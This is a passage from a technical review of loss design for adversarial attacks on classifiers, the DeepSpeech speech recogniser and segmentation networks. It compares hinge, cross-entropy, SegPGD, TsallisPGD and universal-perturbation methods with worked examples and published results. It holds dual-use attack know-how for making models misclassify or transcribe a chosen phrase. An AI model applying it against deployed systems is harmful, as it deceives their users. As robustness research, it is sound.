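Better averaging can't remove the randomness at test time. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes EOT as a kind of transfer attack, because it optimises against an average model but is tested on a single random version of it. In the paper's tests on defences that clean images with a diffusion model, EOT gradients were only slightly more similar to the true gradient than gradients from a different random draw were. An attacker therefore has reason to seek a larger margin even after the average loss looks good.

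### Comparing the cost with a new loss

Most of these experiments concern attacks that stall before success, including those on logit pairing, diversified starts, Jitter and averaging on jagged surfaces. These studies mainly measure how many more inputs the attack fools. Attacks on random models come closest to the problem of a satisfied hinge, because one success against a random model isn't enough. In one experiment, Eustratiadis and colleagues used a hinge-like loss with an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs. Averaging lowered the CIFAR-10 accuracy of k-winners-take-all from 70.2% to 64.5%, but they didn't report margins after success.

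When an attack stalls, the evidence on computation supports trying a new loss before adding restarts. One run of Jitter with 100 iterations beat DLR with five restarts of 200 iterations on all 19 models, using a tenth of the computation. Lee and Chandrakasan likewise found that a corrected loss beat plain cross-entropy when both used the same number of random starts.

The linear example allows a direct comparison when the hinge is satisfied. The table shows the number of gradient computations until the input stops moving, with steps of 0.3, a budget of 1.5, and κ = 0 unless stated otherwise.

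| Attack | Gradient computations | Final margin |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge from the origin | 4 | 1 |
| Hinge, best of ten random starts | About 40 | Usually between 1 and 2 |
| Hinge, 20 copies per step with input noise of 0.1 | About 134 | 2.5 |
| Hinge with κ = 5, or the unclipped margin | 5 | 2.5 |

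## Attacks that must meet many conditions at once

Nearly every attack so far had a single margin to raise, but some must raise many margins with the same perturbation. To change a transcript, the attacker must get every character right. To change a segmentation, which assigns a class to each pixel of an image, the attacker must change the class of as many pixels as possible. One perturbation may also have to work on many images, or on many views of one object. Giving each condition its own hinge makes the plateau useful, because conditions already met drop out of the gradient and only the unmet ones determine it. However, a step towards one condition can undo another that has dropped out.

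### One hinge for each condition

Let m_j be the margin of condition j. The attack minimises

L = Σ c_j·max(-m_j, -κ)

where the weights c_j are positive. Only conditions with a margin below κ contribute to the gradient, and the total loss goes flat only where every condition has reached κ.

How well a hinge loss suits the attacker depends on the goal. If the attack must produce an exact transcript, one wrong character makes it fail, so the attacker has to keep working on the hardest character. In an attack on segmentation, each changed pixel counts separately, and some pixels may be impossible to change within the budget. The hinge loss still applies its full gradient to those pixels, which draws the attack away from pixels it could change.

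### A speech attack from 2018

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text network. DeepSpeech splits each second of audio into 50 frames and gives each frame a probability for every letter, the space and a blank symbol. A greedy decoder takes the most likely symbol in each frame, merges adjacent repeats and then removes the blanks.

Their first version minimised the squared perturbation plus a constant times the network's training loss, the negative log-probability of the target phrase. They tried ten target phrases on each of 100 recordings. The attack always succeeded, with a mean distortion of -31 dB relative to the recording.

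This loss wastes effort on characters that are already right. If the target is "ABCD" and the network outputs "ABCX", the attack only needs to turn the X into a D, but the training loss also rewards making the A more like an A. Carlini and Wagner therefore gave each frame i the hinge

max(-m_i, 0)

where m_i is the target symbol's score minus the highest other score. The paper prints this difference with its sign reversed. The printed loss would be flat until the target symbol led, and would then push it back down.

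The hinge needs a target symbol for every frame, but many frame sequences spell the same phrase. The attack therefore has two stages. The first uses the training loss to find a successful recording, and the most likely symbol in each of its frames becomes that frame's target. The second starts from that recording and minimises the squared perturbation plus the weighted hinges. Every frame therefore starts on its plateau, and the distance term shrinks the perturbation until some frame leaves its plateau.

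Each frame also gets its own weight c_i. A single constant for the whole phrase would have to be large enough for the hardest character, and so larger than the easy characters need.

The second stage lowered the mean distortion from -31 dB to -38 dB, or from about 2.8% of the recording's peak amplitude to about 1.3%. Carlini and Wagner credit the improved loss, but the second stage also fixes the frame sequence and starts from a finished attack, so the hinge may not account for all of the reduction.

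The quieter recordings are guaranteed to work only against a greedy decoder. A beam-search decoder compares whole phrases, taking several frame sequences into account. With that decoder, the output was often closer to the target phrase than to the original but didn't match the target exactly. This is probably because the hinge has no κ, so the target token is only barely ahead in many frames and other phrases remain almost as probable.

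### How a condition is lost again

Two conditions are enough to show the problem. Let their violations at κ = 0 be

u_A = 1 - x1 and u_B = 2 + 0.5·x1 - x2

The margins are m_A = -u_A and m_B = -u_B. Raising x1 helps A but hurts B. The attack starts at the origin and takes plain gradient steps on the sum of the two hinges, with a step size of 0.5. While both conditions are unmet, each step adds 0.25 to x1 and 0.5 to x2.

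After four steps the input is at (1, 2). A is just met, so only B's hinge has a gradient. The next step raises x2 by 0.5 but lowers x1 to 0.75, so A fails again. The table compares this run with one at κ = 0.5.

| Steps | κ = 0: point | m_A | m_B | κ = 0.5: point | m_A | m_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (1, 2) | 0 | -0.5 | (1, 2) | 0 | -0.5 |
| 5 | (0.75, 2.5) | -0.25 | 0.125 | (1.25, 2.5) | 0.25 | -0.125 |
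| 6 | (1.25, 2.5) | 0.25 | -0.125 | (1.5, 3) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7 | (1, 3) | 0 | 0.5 | (1.25, 3.5) | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 8 | (1, 3) | 0 | 0.5 | (1.75, 3.5) | 0.75 | 0.625 |

With κ = 0, the attack loses A to gain B, then loses B to regain A, and finally stops with A only at a tie. With κ = 0.5, both conditions hold from the sixth step on. The seventh step still lowers A's margin by 0.25, but the margin is large enough for A to hold.

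The reserve κ must cover the most that one step can reduce a margin. A step of size η on B changes A's margin by η times the dot product of the two margins' gradients. In this example the change is 0.5·(-0.5) = -0.25, so any κ above 0.25 is enough. Smaller steps would need a smaller κ.

With many conditions, these reductions in margin add up. If 100 unmet conditions each lowered A's margin as much as B does, a single step would reduce it by 25, while A's own hinge can restore only 0.5 per step. A reserve of ordinary size can't absorb that drop. A large κ also means that conditions already met keep contributing to the gradient, which the separate hinges were supposed to prevent.

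### Why cross-entropy fails in the opposite way

In an untargeted attack, cross-entropy puts most of its gradient on the conditions already met. With two classes, the size of a pixel's gradient with respect to each logit equals the wrong class's probability. This is 0.007 when the correct class leads by 5 logits and 0.993 when the wrong class leads by 5, so at these margins one misclassified pixel contributes as much gradient as 148 correctly classified ones.

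The two-condition example shows the result when each condition has its own two-class cross-entropy and the step size stays at 0.5. A, the easier condition at the start, crosses its boundary on the seventh step, by which time B's margin has slipped from -2 to -2.1. From then on, A's gradient keeps growing. After 20 steps A's margin is 5.1 and B's is -4.2, even though points such as (1.75, 3.5) satisfy both conditions.

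*SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports the same imbalance in segmentation attacks, where misclassified pixels accounted for most of the total loss. It also reports that such attacks need many steps. Against one adversarially trained model on Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset, PGD reduced the mean intersection over union (mIoU) to 28.79% after ten steps and 3.95% after 100. A class's intersection over union is the number of pixels correctly assigned to it divided by the number that belong to it in either the true or the predicted map, and mIoU is the average over classes.

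Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, attribute the failure to cross-entropy having no upper bound, so the attack can always increase the loss by making a misclassified pixel more wrong. However, their bounds show that the gradient of one pixel's loss with respect to its logits never exceeds √2 in length. The attack fails because misclassified pixels keep a gradient of nearly that length, while confidently correct pixels are saturated and have almost none.

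### Reweighting the pixels

Most remedies keep cross-entropy but change how strongly each pixel influences the gradient. The table shows this influence for a single pixel with two classes, measured as the size of the loss's slope with respect to the pixel's margin. If the attack takes sign steps, only the proportions within a row matter.

| Loss | m = -5 | m = -1 | m = 0.5 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
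| Hinge, κ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.007 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.007 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| SegPGD, halfway through | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Cross-entropy with the 75% rule | 0.007 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.002 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Tsallis, q = 0 | 0.007 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.007 |
| Tsallis, q = -2 | 0.007 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.000 |

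Masking removes every misclassified pixel from the loss. A hinge at κ = 0 does the same to the unclipped margin, but it is continuous, unlike masked cross-entropy. When a pixel becomes misclassified, its term disappears and the masked loss drops, even though the attack is trying to raise it. A program that keeps the best point from a run should therefore rank points by the number of misclassified pixels. Croce and colleagues also warn that ignored pixels can return to the correct class and make the attack oscillate, as A and B do above.

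SegPGD gradually increases the weight on misclassified pixels. At step t of T, it gives them the weight (t - 1)/(2T) and correctly classified pixels the rest, so the two weights start at 0 and 1 and end almost equal. Gu and colleagues report that this worked better than ignoring misclassified pixels throughout, and better than constant weights of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Logarithmic and exponential schedules worked about as well as the linear one.

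Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, drop a pixel only once the model gives a wrong class a probability of at least 75%, to keep the other pixels' gradients from pushing it back into the correct class. A probability of 75% means a logit lead of at least log 3, or about 1.1, over every other class, so the rule works much like a κ of 1.1. On undefended models, it raised the share of pixels misclassified under PGD by up to 62.5 percentage points over plain cross-entropy. However, plain cross-entropy did unusually badly on Cityscapes, and the comparison didn't include masking that drops pixels as soon as they are misclassified.

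The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Croce and colleagues introduced to these attacks, measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true class. It can't exceed log 2, and its gradient fades as the true class's probability p approaches zero. The table shows that the gradient is largest for narrowly misclassified pixels, so the attack keeps pushing them past the decision boundary, without a fixed cutoff. A pixel misclassified by 5 logits still has a larger gradient than one correctly classified by 5, but by a factor of 7 instead of the 148 under cross-entropy.

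Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, make the weighting adjustable. Their loss for each pixel is

(1 - p^(1-q)) / (1 - q)

which approaches cross-entropy as q approaches 1. Its gradient is that of cross-entropy multiplied by p^(1-q), a factor close to zero for pixels that are already confidently wrong. With two classes, the pull is strongest at p = (1 - q)/(2 - q). The attack raises q steadily from -2 to 1, so it starts with pixels whose true class has a probability near 75% and ends with plain cross-entropy. Like SegPGD, it concentrates on unwon pixels first and returns to the won ones later.

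*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) describes an attack that instead starts with correctly classified pixels of low confidence and spreads outwards to more stable ones, in effect meeting the easy conditions first.

### How the segmentation losses compare

Matyasko and colleagues compared six losses, using the same optimiser, Auto-PGD, and 300 steps for each. The table gives the percentage of pixels still classified correctly for two adversarially trained models, one trained on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and the other on Cityscapes. The mean ranks cover 21 combinations of model and budget, and 1 is best. CosPGD weights each pixel by how similar its output is to the original output.

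| Loss | VOC, 4/255 | VOC, 8/255 | VOC, 12/255 | Cityscapes, 1/255 | Mean rank, accuracy | Mean rank, mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.0 | 77.2 | 53.1 | 16.2 | 5.95 | 5.86 |
| SegPGD | 88.7 | 73.0 | 35.9 | 12.4 | 4.05 | 3.52 |
| CosPGD | 88.8 | 73.1 | 34.6 | 3.0 | 2.81 | 2.57 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 88.7 | 74.0 | 38.4 | 3.8 | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 89.2 | 73.8 | 31.5 | 2.7 | 2.43 | 2.76 |
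| TsallisPGD | 88.7 | 72.8 | 30.7 | 4.1 | 1.38 | 1.57 |

Plain cross-entropy is clearly the wrong choice at larger budgets. TsallisPGD has the best average rank, but its lead is often less than a point, and three other losses do better on the Cityscapes model. Neither this comparison nor the earlier one by Croce and colleagues includes a plain hinge on the logits, so the evidence for hinges in segmentation is indirect.

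How much weight the won pixels should get seems to depend on the budget. Masked cross-entropy differs from plain cross-entropy only in ignoring these pixels. At 12/255 this lowers accuracy by over 20 points, but at 4/255 the masked attack is slightly weaker than the plain one, presumably because some of the ignored pixels become correctly classified again. Runs with a fixed q follow a similar pattern. On both VOC and ADE20K, a more varied set of scenes, the best value for lowering accuracy was 0.5 at 4/255, 0 at 8/255 and -1 at 12/255. Many pixels are out of reach with a small budget, so it is more effective to focus on those near the decision boundary, while a large budget makes it worthwhile to target confidently classified pixels.

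Since no single q is best everywhere, a tester with time to spare can run several and keep the best result for each image. On the VOC model at 12/255, this lowered accuracy to 27.2%, compared with 31.5% for the best single q.

Part of the apparent difference between losses comes from the optimiser. At 12/255, CosPGD reduced the same VOC model's accuracy to 56.6% in the tests by Croce and colleagues, but to 34.6% in the newer comparison by Matyasko and colleagues. Masked cross-entropy reduced it to 31.5% in both. This is probably because Croce and colleagues used the improved optimiser only for their own losses, whereas Matyasko and colleagues used it for all six.

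To escape points where it gets stuck, the improved attack spends the first 30% of its steps at twice the allowed budget, the next 30% at one and a half times the budget and the last 40% at the budget itself. Each time the limit shrinks, the attack projects the perturbation back within it. In almost every case, this beat both 300 ordinary steps and three random restarts of 100 steps each.

In a targeted attack, each pixel's target class comes from another image's segmentation. In *Multiclass ASMA vs Targeted PGD Attack in Image Segmentation*, Vo, Xie and Patel (2022) tested an attack that masks out pixels already in their target class when it computes the gradient. It did worse than plain PGD on a 21-class problem, and they suspect that the gradient became too sparse. The two attacks also differed in their step rules and distance limits, so this small study is weak evidence against masking.

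### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation is a single change meant to make a model misclassify most images it is added to, so each image is a condition for the attack to meet. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) describes the images as competing for the perturbation. According to the paper, an attack that uses uncapped cross-entropy tends towards "winner-takes-all", where the model makes very confident errors on some images and classifies the others correctly.

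They cap each image's loss at -log 0.2, so that an image stops contributing to the gradient once the model gives its true class a probability below 20%. The cap creates a plateau like the hinge's. With two classes, the plateau begins at a margin of log 4, or about 1.39, so the cap includes a reserve. In the two-condition example, such a cap stops A from contributing on the twelfth step, and the attack meets B about 30 steps later.

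*Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) independently proposed the same kind of cap. On the ImageNet network Inception-v3, a cap of 9 gave a stronger attack than no cap. This cap is much looser, because an image keeps contributing until the probability of its true class falls to about 0.01%. A cap can evidently help without being close to the decision boundary, although the best value probably depends on the model. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (2023) still uses a capped cross-entropy.

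The older method went through the images one by one and used DeepFool to extend the perturbation whenever it didn't fool the current image. (Shafahi and colleagues print this condition in reverse.) Extending the perturbation for one image can undo its success on another, and the procedure isn't guaranteed to converge. With the same 5,000 images and ten passes, the older method reduced Inception-v1's accuracy on new images from 69.7% to 40.7%. The capped loss with sign steps reduced it to 19.8% in about a twentieth of the time. The two methods differ in more than the cap, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cap's effect.

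*Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) provides a cleaner test of the plateau. It compares three losses for making targeted universal perturbations: the logit loss, the same loss with each image dropping out once its margin reaches κ, and the full hinge, which also lowers the highest other logit. The table gives the percentage of images that each network then classified as the target, a sea lion, averaged over five runs.

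| Network | Logit loss | Logit loss with a plateau | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 47.1 | 49.4 | 57.6 |
| GoogLeNet | 56.9 | 58.4 | 57.9 |
| VGG-16 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 80.3 |
| VGG-19 | 73.1 | 72.3 | 75.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 69.1 | 70.6 | 71.4 |

The first two columns differ only in the plateau, which helped on four of the five networks by 1.5 to 3.8 points. This benefit is modest, given a standard deviation between runs of up to 2.5 points, and the evidence comes from only one target class. Zhang and colleagues prefer the logit loss with a plateau, which caused the most misclassifications when any wrong class counts, but the hinge reached the target class more often on three networks.

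### Choosing a direction that keeps what is won

An attack can look for a step that doesn't harm the conditions already met, instead of building up a reserve. Multi-objective optimisation computes a separate gradient for each condition and searches for weights that add up to 1 and make the weighted sum of the gradients as short as possible. Unless that sum is zero, a small enough step along it improves every condition.

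In the two-condition example, the margins of A and B have the gradients (1, 0) and (-0.5, 1). The shortest weighted average of these gradients gives A a weight of 0.54 and points along (0.31, 0.46). Moving in this direction raises both margins at the same rate, even from (1, 2), where the hinge lowered A's margin while raising B's. A's margin stays constant if A's weight is one third and falls if the weight is lower.

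Equal progress is wasteful once A is met. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a penalty, multiplied by a constant λ, that shifts weight from the conditions already met to the others. When A is met and B is not, the penalty equals 2λ times the square of A's weight. Minimising the total then gives A a weight of 3.5/(6.5 + 4λ). At λ = 1 this weight is one third, so the step leaves A unchanged and advances only B. With a larger λ, the step sets A back, as it does with the hinge.

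Bui and colleagues report that their method beat earlier ones at fooling several models with one perturbation, at making universal perturbations and at finding examples that stay adversarial under several kinds of image transformation. They average the loss within each kind of transformation, as in EOT. The method needs a separate gradient for every condition at every step, which is practical for six models but not for the 100,000 or more pixels of a segmentation. Their algorithm also returns the last point of the run instead of the one that met the most conditions.
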